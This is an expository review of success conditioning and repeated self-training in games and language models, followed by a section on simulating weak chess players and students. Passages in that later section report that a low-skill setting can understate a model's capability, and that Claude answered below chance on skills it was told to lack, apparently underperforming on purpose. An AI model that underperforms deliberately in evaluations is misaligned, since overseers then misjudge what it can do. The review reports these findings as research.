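As in the card game, an agent tends to be too cautious when a good result needs a series of later moves that few of the recorded players would make. It tends to be too bold when results depend on chance, especially when the average result is poor but a few prizes are large and the agent is asked for one of them. Asking for a minimum score that safe play can reach reduces this boldness, as does replacing recorded scores with averages.

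Both errors can affect the same choice. Suppose a player can buy the lottery ticket or start a sequence of ten diamonds that earns 10 points if completed and nothing otherwise. Half of the recorded players buy the ticket, and half play a first diamond, then choose their other nine cards at random. Only 1 in 512 of those who start the sequence completes it, while 1 in 100 ticket buyers wins. A model conditioned on scoring 10 points therefore buys the ticket 84% of the time. It would complete the sequence every time it started one, but because it usually buys the ticket, it averages about 1.7 points.

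## How much does conditioning on success improve play, once and repeatedly?

The agent that mostly buys lottery tickets averages 1.7 points out of a possible 10, while the players it learned from averaged 0.06. Conditioning on success raised the average score almost 30-fold but left it far below the maximum.

Russo works out how large such an improvement is. In a given situation, let π₀(a) be the share of recorded players who choose action a, Q(a) the win rate of those who choose it, and V the win rate of everyone in that situation. Bayes' rule then gives the policy conditioned on winning:

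π₊(a) = π₀(a) × Q(a) / V

Conditioning multiplies each action's probability by how its win rate compares with the average. Russo proves that three quantities are then equal in every situation:

- The relative advantage is the proportional gain in the win rate from making this one choice by π₊ and leaving the rest of the game to the recorded players.
- The policy change is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, Σ (π₊(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a).
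- The action-influence is the variance of the win rates Q(a) under the recorded choices, divided by V². It measures how much the choice of action matters to the result.

The proof takes a few lines. Let r(a) = Q(a)/V − 1, the proportion by which an action beats the average. Weighted by the recorded choices, r averages zero. Since π₊ = π₀ × (1 + r), the policy change is Σ π₀r². The action-influence is the same sum, because the variance of Q is V² times the variance of r. The relative advantage is

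Σ π₊r = Σ π₀(1 + r)r = Σ π₀r + Σ π₀r² = Σ π₀r²

This holds for the first card of the three-cards game. The win rates of 1/4 after a diamond and 1/2 after a heart average 3/8, with a standard deviation of 1/8, so the action-influence is (1/8 ÷ 3/8)² = 1/9. Conditioning moves each card's probability by 1/6, so the policy change is 2 × (1/6)² ÷ (1/2) = 1/9. The relative advantage is also 1/9, the gain calculated earlier.

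After a first diamond, only one of the two cards can still win, so the action-influence is 1 and conditioning doubles the win rate. After a first heart, the cards make no difference, so the action-influence is 0.

### When one round does almost nothing

The method is weakest on the slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, where the action-influence is (0.005 ÷ 0.5)² = 0.0001. One round of conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the way to the 50.5% that always playing the better machine would give. With enough data, comparing the two machines' average payouts would identify the better one.

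Russo thinks that when exact success conditioning fails, it typically does so by hardly changing the policy. To detect this without playing new games, one can add up the policy change along each recorded winning game and average the totals. In the card game, every winner passes through the opening, where the policy change is 1/9, and a third of them also pass through the two later positions where it is 1. The average is 1/9 + 1/3 × 2 = 7/9. The real score rises from 3/8 to 2/3, which is also a relative increase of 7/9. The match isn't always exact, because the estimate assumes that the new agent reaches each position as often as the recorded players did. In a four-card version, the estimate is 96% and the real gain is 92%.

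This makes success conditioning related to trust-region methods in reinforcement learning, which look for the best change to a policy while limiting how far it can move. They need a limit because win rates measured on the old behaviour become unreliable once the behaviour changes. Russo proves that conditioning on success gives the largest estimated gain of any policy whose chi-squared distance from the data, added up over winning games, is no greater than the action-influence added up in the same way. The limit therefore comes from the data, whereas normally somebody has to choose it. The proof relies on the estimated gain being a sum of products, in which the change in each action's probability is multiplied by the difference between its win rate and the average. For a fixed amount of change, such a sum is largest when the changes are proportional to the differences in win rate, as they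 are under conditioning.

The chi-squared distance divides by the original probability, so limiting it tightly restricts how much more likely rare actions can become. If players choose an action once in 10,000 times, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets its probability rise to about 1%, whereas a limit of 1 on the KL divergence from the old policy would let it rise to about 15%. Conditioning also can't multiply an action's probability by more than 1/V, because no win rate can exceed 100%. If players win half their games, a brilliant move that 1% of them find can rise to at most 2%.

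### Why luck doesn't break the guarantee

A sum of squares is never negative, so making one choice by π₊ and leaving the rest to the recorded players wins at least as often as leaving every choice to them. For the same reason, making the next choice by π₊ can't lower the win rate either, and so on to the end of the game. Exact conditioning on a win therefore never lowers the win rate below that in the data.

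The guarantee assumes that the agent samples from the exact conditional probabilities and that the description of the situation includes whatever the recorded players based their choices on. It therefore doesn't cover the trader with private data, whose imitator profits half as often. If several players of different strengths produced the data, the description must include the game so far, because earlier moves show who is playing.

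The agent must also condition on the result that matters. Russo calls a target such as 10 points in the lottery a proxy. Russo's method for turning scores into yes-or-no successes without distorting them is to scale them to between 0 and 1, then label each game a success with a probability equal to its scaled score. The success rate then equals the average scaled score, so the guarantee covers the average score too.

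A proxy can do better or worse than these faithful labels. Russo gives an exact formula for a single choice:

gain with the proxy ÷ gain with faithful labels = √(proxy's action-influence ÷ faithful action-influence) × correlation

The correlation is between the actions' success rates under the two definitions. For the lottery, where half the players take 1 certain point and half buy a 1% chance of 10, the formula gives these results:

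| What counts as success | Action-influence | Correlation with the average score | Average score after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 0.67 | 1 | 0.92 |
| At least 1 point | 0.96 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 points | 1 | −1 | 0.10 |

Asking for 10 points has the largest action-influence of the three, so it moves the policy furthest, but in the wrong direction. Asking for at least 1 point works better than the faithful labels because it separates the two choices more sharply.

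Russo finds the same pattern in a game with 100 options. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but tend to give results near 0 or 1, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Counting moderately high scores as successes picks out the reliable option better than faithful labels do. If the threshold for success is set too high, though, conditioning favours the volatile options and play becomes worse than in the data. So a small policy change shows that conditioning has achieved little, but a large one indicates better play only if the definition of success is sound.

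Even with the right goal, an agent that imitates winners won't win as often as they did, because imitation, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". In the card game, the recorded winners won all of their games by definition, while an agent that copies their choices exactly wins two thirds of its games.

Luck also affects how well a network can learn from winning games, because the winners may seldom have met the situations that follow bad luck. Suppose a network's average prediction loss on winning games exceeds the best possible loss by Δ. Russo proves that its success rate then differs from that of exact conditioning by at most

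√(M × Δ / 2)

Here M is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the exact agent meets a situation to how often the recorded winners did. (The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses it as defined here.) Without chance, M is 1, and an excess loss of 0.02 can change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. If M is 25, because the agent meets some unlucky situation 25 times as often as the winners did, the same loss can change the success rate by up to 50 points.

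### Playing, keeping the wins and conditioning again

The agent's own games can now serve as the data for another round of conditioning. In the choice between the lottery ticket and the ten diamonds, after one round of conditioning on 10 points, the agent starts the diamonds only 16% of the time but always completes them. So in its own games, starting the diamonds always wins, while buying a ticket wins 1% of the time. A second round raises the probability of starting the diamonds to 95% and the average score from 1.7 to 9.5.

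The card game improves more slowly:

| Rounds of conditioning | Diamond first | Win rate after a diamond | Win rate after a heart | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

The first round makes the opening worse but fixes the later play, and each later round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. Predictor-policy incoherence fades because the data now come from a player who can follow up a diamond. In the ten-card version, the first round lowers the probability of a diamond opening to 1/257, and eight more rounds return it to 1/2.

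For a single choice, the formula after k rounds is

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) × Q(a)^k

The ratio of the win rates determines how fast repeated conditioning improves play. For the two slot machines, the ratio is 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the odds of choosing the better machine grow by about 2% per round. It takes about 230 rounds to reach the point of choosing it 99% of the time.

### Does it always reach the best policy?

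Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning approaches an optimal policy, provided the original players had some chance of choosing every action in every situation. Their proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the formula above applies, so the probability of any action worse than the best shrinks by a constant factor each round, relative to the probability of the best action, and approaches zero. Once the last moves are nearly perfect, the win rates after the move before them hardly change, so the same argument applies to that move, and so on back to the opening.

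The written proof has gaps. It describes the best play as a fixed sequence of actions, although in a game of chance the right move can depend on what has happened. Its claim that equally good actions keep their original proportions is also false for moves before the last. Suppose opening with a heart always wins. Both openings are then equally good for a perfect player, but the first round of conditioning cuts the diamond's probability from 1/2 to 1/5, where it stays because both openings always win from then on. The main conclusion still holds, since others have proved it separately.

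Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues gave an earlier proof in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021). They studied a method that weights each recorded action by the return that followed it and fits a new policy to the result. This gives the same update, with average returns in place of win rates. They proved that repeating it leads to the best policy, as long as the learner can represent any policy, and that each round's improvement depends on the variance of the action values. Their main proof requires every reward to be positive, and an appendix treats harder cases. For a finite number of situations and actions, they also showed that the remaining gap to the best policy eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but they did not show how many rounds pass before that begins.

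In 2026, Russo still listed the behaviour of repeated conditioning as an open direction. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, then proved that it converges under broader conditions and worked out how many rounds it takes. In their proof, win rates never fall from one round to the next and can't rise forever. If an available action kept beating the average by a fixed proportion, its probability would grow by that proportion each round and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. So the advantage of every available action must vanish.

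For a single choice, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best average score provably grows no faster than log(1/ε). The formula guarantees that the slot-machine player will come within 0.0001 of the best success rate in 461 rounds, about twice the 230 it needs. This guarantee becomes very weak if the two best actions are almost equally good, but a second bound on the number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε and otherwise depends only on how often the original players chose the best action.

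Their result for longer tasks is much weaker. It covers tasks where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, and the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/εᵖ. The exponent p can be very large. Their explicit formula gives about 98 if γ is 0.9 and the best action in the worst situation is initially worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That many rounds would be impractical, but this is an upper bound on the worst case, and actual progress can be fast, as in the card game. Brun and Sun acknowledge that standard planning algorithms have far better guarantees, but they regard the slowness as partly an advantage, since the policy changes gradually and keeps trying all the actions it started with.

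If an action has probability zero in the original data, conditioning on success leaves it at zero, however many rounds follow. Brun and Sun therefore prove convergence only to the best policy that uses only actions from that data.

Rare actions can also vanish when the number of games is limited. In the ten-card game, a random player completes ten diamonds once in 1,024 attempts on average, so there is a 38% chance that nobody does so in 1,000 recorded games. A model that counts winners' moves would then give a diamond opening zero probability, and further rounds of conditioning would not restore it.

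### Two rounds of tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested repeated conditioning on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, each marked with its result. They then conditioned it on winning and had it play 10,000 games against an opponent who moved at random, with the model always moving first. They trained the model further on these games, then repeated the process. The table gives average scores over four runs of the whole experiment, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw, and the incoherence κ when the model moves first.

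| Rounds of retraining | Conditioned, moving first | Conditioned, moving second | Unconditioned, moving first | Unconditioned, moving second | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.713 | 0.615 | 0.573 | 0.333 | 4.48 |
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.328 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.318 | 4.63 |

Conditioning alone improved play a lot, especially when the model moved second. The first round of retraining added about 0.11 to the conditioned model's score as first player. The second round added 0.01, which could be chance. A perfect player would score close to 1 against random moves, so the model could still have improved a lot after two rounds.

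In theory, a model retrained on a conditioned agent's games should play like that agent without being conditioned. After one round of retraining it does, scoring 0.725 to the agent's 0.713. After two rounds it scores only 0.768, while the agent whose games it was trained on scored 0.823. The network evidently didn't learn everything in those games, which may be why the incoherence fell and then rose again. In the card game, one round with exact conditioning cuts incoherence from 1.44 to 0.06.

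The experiment also has a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. The original model was trained on a list in which every possible game appears once, but random players are 24 times as likely to produce a particular game that ends after five moves as a particular game that fills the board. The model therefore mispredicted its opponent's moves as well as its own later moves, and retraining would correct both errors. This may help explain why the conditioned model also improved when moving second, even though it never moved second in the retraining games. A cleaner test would begin with games between random players.

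### The same loop in language models

Developers of language models routinely use one round of success conditioning, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They have a model attempt many tasks, discard the failures and train on the successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined this with reinforcement learning. They began with a small set of worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained on the best outputs of the resulting model, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

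The two methods are closer than they look. Let ρ be the model's success rate. The direction in which a small change to the model raises ρ fastest is

∇ρ = ρ × (the average of ∇ log π over successful attempts)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the attempt. The term in brackets is the direction in which ordinary training on the successes would move the model. Russo concludes that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, is success conditioning with fresh attempts after every small step, if the reward is simply pass or fail. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes many training steps on the same batch of successes instead.

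When a model writes text, the only randomness is in its own choices, so one round of exact conditioning would in principle make every answer correct. In practice the gain is often small because the model has to generalize from a few questions to new ones, which none of the convergence theorems covers.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) measured the difference on a counting task with a 4-billion-parameter base model. The model wrote 192 answers to each of up to 100 questions, and Chaudhry trained it on the correct answers. For comparison, Chaudhry trained another copy on the same questions with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The table shows accuracy on new questions when the model always picks its most probable next word.

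| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% |
| One round on correct answers | 65.9% to 69.6% |
| Three rounds on correct answers | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% to 78.8% |

The ranges cover different sets of questions. On the set used for the three-round test, the extra rounds recovered about 30% of GRPO's lead over a single round. GRPO had more attempts on that set, but its lead was similar where both methods had the same number. When the model sampled its words, one round did raise accuracy, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. However, rewarding the model only for stating an answer in the right format raised it to 60%, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with better reasoning.

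Part of the trouble may be that few of the successes in the training data came from hard questions. In the mixed set of questions, these accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. This wouldn't matter under exact conditioning, which treats each situation separately. But Štrupl and colleagues point out that when a learner can't fit everything, the method gives most weight to situations that are common and already go well. GRPO's gains, by contrast, came mostly from hard questions. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per question might narrow the gap.

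These results come from one artificial task and one small model. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on successes was competitive with GRPO. According to Chaudhry, they had about 860,000 questions and generated new answers at every iteration. Chaudhry thinks these differences could explain the conflicting results, but didn't test generating new answers at every iteration.

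Discarding failures also wastes information. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained software agents on earlier attempts to fix bugs. Training only on attempts that passed all the tests improved the rate of solved tasks by 2.4%. The improvement was 3.7% when they also kept the failed attempts and had another language model mark the mistaken steps. Those steps stayed in the model's context, but it wasn't trained to produce them.

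Lucky successes are a problem here too, since a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a paper on a model for robots and other physical agents, generated four solutions to each question and favoured those whose final answers agreed, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. This resembles a crude version of ESPER's averaging, because one success counts for less when similar attempts fail.

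### Can a model learn what it never does?

Repeated conditioning can't supply actions that a model would never take, but another model's successful attempts can include them. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that GRPO learns nothing from a question if none of the sampled answers is correct. Developers often get around this by training on another model's successes. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a large model rarely completed enough of a long task to pass, so the researchers trained it on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6, before starting reinforcement learning. *Marathoner* (2026) similarly trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 runs in which Kimi K3 had passed every test.

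Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Chaudhry's results support the second view. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the base model solved 98% at least once, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%. On a single sampled attempt, GRPO raised accuracy from 42.5% to at least 70%.

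The changes may also be concentrated in a few places. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with a version trained by GRPO on 120 competition mathematics problems. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated text with the base model, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token (a word or piece of a word) wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Using the base model's top-ranked token at those positions helped much less.

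Action-influence may explain this. Most words in a solution hardly affect whether it succeeds, so conditioning on success would change only the few that do. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure success rates for alternative words, so this remains a guess. Each borrowed word can still have a large effect, because it influences everything the base model writes afterwards. Just starting every solution with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain.

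Douglas and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own attempts helps partly by removing delusions and incoherence. The mathematics supports this as a possible cause. But better formatting, more practice on hard questions and learning from failures would also raise scores, and none of these language-model experiments separates those effects from the effect of a model better predicting its own later play.

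## Can a model be made to play badly at a chosen level?

Beginners want chess opponents they can beat, and trainee teachers want to practise on pupils who make typical mistakes. Both need a model that makes the mistakes a weak player or pupil would make. One can condition a predictive model on a loss, condition it on low skill, or tell a capable assistant to underperform, and each method leads to different mistakes.

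### Conditioning on a loss

The random players in Douglas and colleagues' three-cards game lose 62.5% of their games. In 3/8 of all games they open with a diamond and lose, and in 1/4 they open with a heart and lose. So

P(diamond first | loss) = (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/4) = 3/5

An agent conditioned on losing loses every game that it opens with a diamond, because it never completes the set of three. It loses half the games that it opens with a heart. Altogether it loses

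3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 4/5

or 80% of its games. A second round of conditioning, on its own lost games, would raise this to 87.5%.

After two diamonds, a random player completes the set half the time, while this agent always plays a heart. To lose more often than a random player, an agent needs either a bad habit or information about which cards win. This agent uses that information, so it doesn't play like a novice.

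A loss is also poor evidence of weakness. On a site that matches players of equal rating, weak and strong players lose about equally often. Suppose that 80% of beginners notice an attack on their queen and then lose half their games, while 20% overlook it and lose 90%. Among the beginners who went on to lose, the share who overlooked the attack is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%

A model of beginners should overlook the attack 20% of the time. If we also condition it on a loss, it overlooks the attack 31% of the time and imitates beginners less accurately.

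Skill conditioning rightly aims to predict the move of a player with a given ability. A capable agent that underperforms, by contrast, can reach a beginner's score without making a beginner's mistakes. Told to get 40% of some sums right, it could solve them all and then give wrong answers to a random 60%, whereas a child with the same score would mostly fail the harder ones.

### What changes inside Maia-2

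Maia-2 replaces the nine Maia networks with one that takes the position and both players' ratings as inputs, so it can predict the moves of weak or strong players without retraining. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside the network when only the ratings change.

The network represents ratings as learned lists of numbers, which affect how its two transformer blocks combine information about the position. The features it first extracts from the board are the same at every rating, and so is the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each move. When the network is given a low rating and leaves a knight to be captured, its internal state may no longer represent the threat, or may still represent it without this affecting the move.

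To tell these apart, the researchers needed positions where the rating made a clear difference. They ran Maia-2 at all 11 rating settings on positions from Lichess, giving both players the same rating. They kept the positions where Maia-2's top move changed from an inferior move to Stockfish's choice as the rating rose, and never changed back. From these 2.28 million positions, they selected the 1.15 million where the move at the lowest setting was a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

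Next they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the network's internal state to judge whether a fact about the position is true. Most of the 172 facts were about whether a piece on a particular square had more attackers than defenders, and others covered forks, pins and exposed kings. Each fact was true in half of its probe's examples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and accuracy for a typical fact varied by only about half a percentage point across the ratings. Accuracy fell to about 93% when a probe trained at the highest rating was tested at the lowest, so the rating does change the internal state slightly.

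The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained a separate version for each of the 71 facts that had enough suitable positions, with the best move as the target at every rating. In another test, they left the parameters unchanged and amplified the internal features most closely associated with the relevant fact. They had found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate parts. The table shows how often the network chose the best move in positions not used in training.

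| Rating setting | Unchanged network | Relevant features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying randomly chosen features raised accuracy in the lowest band only to 16.3%, so the choice of features mattered. A final layer trained only on internal states from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. The information that supports strong moves therefore seems to be present in much the same form when the network predicts a weak player. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating mainly changes how the network uses this information, so a test at a low setting can understate what a model is capable of.

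### How much does this prove?

The researchers selected only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest rating setting and right at the highest, which exaggerates the contrast between ratings. The 14.4% is an average over the two lowest settings. Since accuracy at the lowest is zero, Maia-2 must be right about 29% of the time at the second lowest. The data also exclude positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, where we would most expect it to lack knowledge.

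Each retrained layer also had a considerable hint. The layer for a threatened piece on a certain square, for example, was given only positions where that threat existed and the best move dealt with it. Human beginners would also play better if told which piece was in danger. On positions that involved other facts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original layer in every band but the lowest. So the experiment didn't uncover a generally strong player inside the weak one, because such a player would have to work out which of many facts matters in each position.

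The 172 facts also describe only the current position. They don't cover the results of looking several moves ahead, which may be where strong and weak players differ most.

Still, it would be surprising if the knowledge had disappeared, because a network has to detect an attack on a knight to predict how often beginners overlook it. Even a perfect predictor of beginners would have to do this, so the retained knowledge doesn't make Maia-2 a bad imitation. The network also needed data on how often beginners overlook such attacks, which it got from their games. It would be interesting to run the same probes on the original Maia network for 1100-rated players, which had no strong players' games to learn from.

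### Language models as weak students

A language model that is only told to act like a struggling pupil has no comparable record to draw on. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a competence paradox, in which a model trained to be broadly capable and to correct itself is asked to show partial knowledge and keep misconceptions. They argue that the model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so expert habits continue to shape its answers.

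Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but it sets useful requirements. Suppose a simulated child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, and so answers 35 to 52 − 27. The child should make the same mistake with 63 − 48 and answer 25, and shouldn't give explanations that show an understanding of borrowing. But the child should get 58 − 23 right, because the misconception makes no difference there. A simulator could match the child's overall error rate and still fail all of these tests.

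Maia-2 suggests that a model can predict mistakes well without losing any of its knowledge. Simulating a pupil in conversation is harder, because the pupil also has to explain its answers, and a single sentence can reveal knowledge the pupil shouldn't have.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, looked for such slips in conversations between human teachers and simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of its knowledge, misconceptions and ways of reasoning. The researchers use the term "competence leakage" for cases where a pupil shows more ability than its profile allows. They studied 130 conversations containing 3,339 pupil replies. They chose only conversations with at least one breach of the profile, so the data don't show how common breaches are overall.

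Pupils used knowledge or methods they shouldn't have had in 37% of breaches in a first-grade addition exercise, 67% in third-grade subtraction and 55% in fifth-grade science. In 8% to 12% of breaches, they showed too much awareness of their own thinking, for example by recognising a misconception they were supposed to keep. The paper describes excess ability as the predominant kind of breach in all three exercises, but these two forms account for at most 44% of breaches in the addition exercise.

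The researchers then repeated the teachers' remarks that had led to leaks in the subtraction and science exercises. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played those pupils, leaked again in 62% of the subtraction cases when it received only the teacher's question, and in 88% when it received the original conversation first. In science, the figures were 22% and 37%. Part of this difference is probably a selection effect, because the researchers had picked conversations in which this model had leaked. But the question alone also produced the fewest leaks in four of the five model configurations they tested, so conversation probably makes leaks more likely. Xu and colleagues suggest that the need to respond to the teacher competes with the instruction to keep a misconception.

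More capable models generally leaked less, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. In conversations, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more often when it reasoned at length than when it didn't reason at all. These small differences are uncertain because language models mostly judged what counted as a leak. When people checked about 200 replies on which at least three of the four judging models had agreed, they accepted the models' verdict 81% of the time.

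### Thoughts that are too tidy

Novices often think in fragments, and language models don't imitate this well. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used records of ten students who spoke their thoughts while solving chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's latest remark, told it to act as a novice and asked for the next thought. They then compared its responses with 630 remarks the students had made.

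When one student said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a complete solution. Its continuations generally followed from the previous remark much more closely than the students' own next remarks did. The difference was 0.22 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, and it rose to 0.44 when the model also received the problem, the student's entries and the tutoring program's feedback.

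The model also had to predict whether students would get the next step right. Students did so about 36% of the time, but the model's average estimate was 69%, rising to 83% with the extra information. Its estimates were barely better than chance at distinguishing successful steps from failed ones. Asking for a yes or no reduced the overestimate but didn't make the predictions much more informative.

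Borchers and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training text written largely by experts, who leave out their hesitations and false starts. The study used very short prompts, so a detailed description of a novice might have produced better results. However, the researchers found the same pattern with a smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B.

Models aren't very good at judging what students find difficult, either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of how hard questions are with how hard people found them. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that the average rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.34, less than the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. A model that is better at solving the questions evidently isn't necessarily better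 at judging who will struggle with them.

### Wrong answers on purpose

With detailed prompts, it is possible to control a model's score quite precisely. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o school mathematics questions with four possible answers. Each prompt stated which skills the simulated pupil had kept and which it had forgotten. The researchers measured the gap between the requested profile and the result as

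RMSE = √( (1/K) × Σ (kᵢ − aᵢ)² )

Here K is the number of skills, kᵢ is 1 for a kept skill and 0 for a forgotten one, and aᵢ is the share of that skill's questions the model answered correctly. Prompts with only instructions or only examples left a gap of 0.46 to 0.59. Prompts with both reduced it to 0.08 for fourth-grade questions and 0.12 for fifth-grade ones.

These gaps are too small for a pupil who really lacks the skills. A pupil who has forgotten a skill can still guess, and will get a quarter of the questions on it right. If a pupil has forgotten half the skills and answers every other question correctly, the gap is √(0.5 × 0.25²) = 0.18. The average over all 16 possible fourth-grade profiles is 0.17. A model with a gap of 0.08 must therefore do worse than guessing on the forgotten skills.

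Claude got none of the fourth-grade fraction questions right when fractions were among the skills it was supposed to have forgotten. Someone guessing would get all of 20 such questions wrong only about once in 300 attempts. Like the agent that loses 80% of its card games, the model was probably using the knowledge it was supposed to lack. The prompts had told it to make consistent mistakes on those skills, so it is better described as a capable agent underperforming than as a simulated novice. GPT-4o had the opposite problem and still got 38% of the same questions right.

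A misconception can push a score below guessing, so a score that low doesn't prove that the mistakes are deliberate. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will choose 35 for 52 − 27 every time that option is available. To separate the two explanations, one would have to check whether a model's wrong answers all follow from the same misconception. Apartsin and colleagues measured only whether answers were right or wrong.

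### Training on students' mistakes

A different approach is to train the model on what particular students did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, first trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the pooled records of 100 to 200 students in one subject. They then trained separate copies on the records of individual students, producing simulators of 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. They compared these with GPT-5.4, prompted with a description of each student. The table gives scores out of 100 on records not used in training. The baseline is Maia-2 for chess, and the same small model without the additional training for the other subjects.

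| Subject | What had to match the student | Baseline | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The move played | 45.4 | 23.2 | 51.5 |
| English writing | The rate and types of errors | 51.3 | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics | The answer chosen out of four | 49.2 | 61.2 | 63.8 |

Training on real records helped in every subject. The gain over GPT-5.4 was largest in chess, but perhaps only because GPT-5.4 is bad at predicting chess moves at any level. In mathematics, where language models are strong, the gain was less than three points. Maia-2, given only the position and the players' ratings, correctly predicted almost twice as many moves as GPT-5.4. Knowing how players of a certain rating usually move evidently helped more than a description of the individual.

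Yang and colleagues also tested how the simulated students responded to teaching. After an explanation of a mistake, the simulated mathematics students gave the correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues treat a higher figure as better because a simulator that ignores explanations is useless for training a tutor. But the test measured whether the answer was correct, not whether it matched what the real student did next. A pupil who corrects nine mistakes in ten after one explanation may be learning unrealistically fast. Xu and colleagues counted it as a violation if a simulated pupil learned from the conversation when its profile required a fixed misconception.

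The simulators may still be useful for training tutors. Yang and colleagues trained AI chess tutors by rewarding explanations that led a simulated student to a better move. Competitive chess players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of the explanations from the tutor trained with StudentSim, compared with 71.6% of those from the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. However, only the StudentSim tutor's training included a penalty for misdescribing the board, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

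### Without real students' records

Records of real students are often hard to get. PS², a method from Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, blends a strong language model with a smaller one that they trained on wrong solutions. To choose each word, a program combines the two models' logits, which are the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities:

blended score = (1 − p) × weak model's score + p × strong model's score

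Suppose the weak model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, the strong model gives it 90%, and both put the rest on the same mistake. The odds of the right answer are then 1/4 and 9. At p = 0.5 the blend multiplies these odds and takes the square root, giving odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. Raising p gradually makes the simulated student stronger. If developers know how well a group of real students scored, they can try many values of p and choose the one that brings the simulated student's score closest to the group's.

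In the paper's tests with three, five and seven levels of ability, PS² kept the levels in the right order, but prompting sometimes didn't. When the prompts differed in how much relevant knowledge they contained, the simulated student meant to be weakest scored highest. The researchers also used the simulated students to predict the difficulty of mathematics questions, and compared the predictions with real students' results. The correlation was 0.43 for PS², or 0.44 when they matched it to real scores, and 0.38 for prompts that stated a level of ability. But on one of two sets of science questions, the prompts did better, with a correlation of 0.27 against 0.22 for PS².

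GPT-4o generated the mistakes used to train PS², so they reflect a language model's predictions of what students get wrong. Matching the blend to real scores can correct how many mistakes the simulated student makes, but not which ones. It is unclear how much the training on mistakes contributed. When the researchers used an ordinary small model as the weak one, the answers were closer to real students' on one measure and further away on two others.

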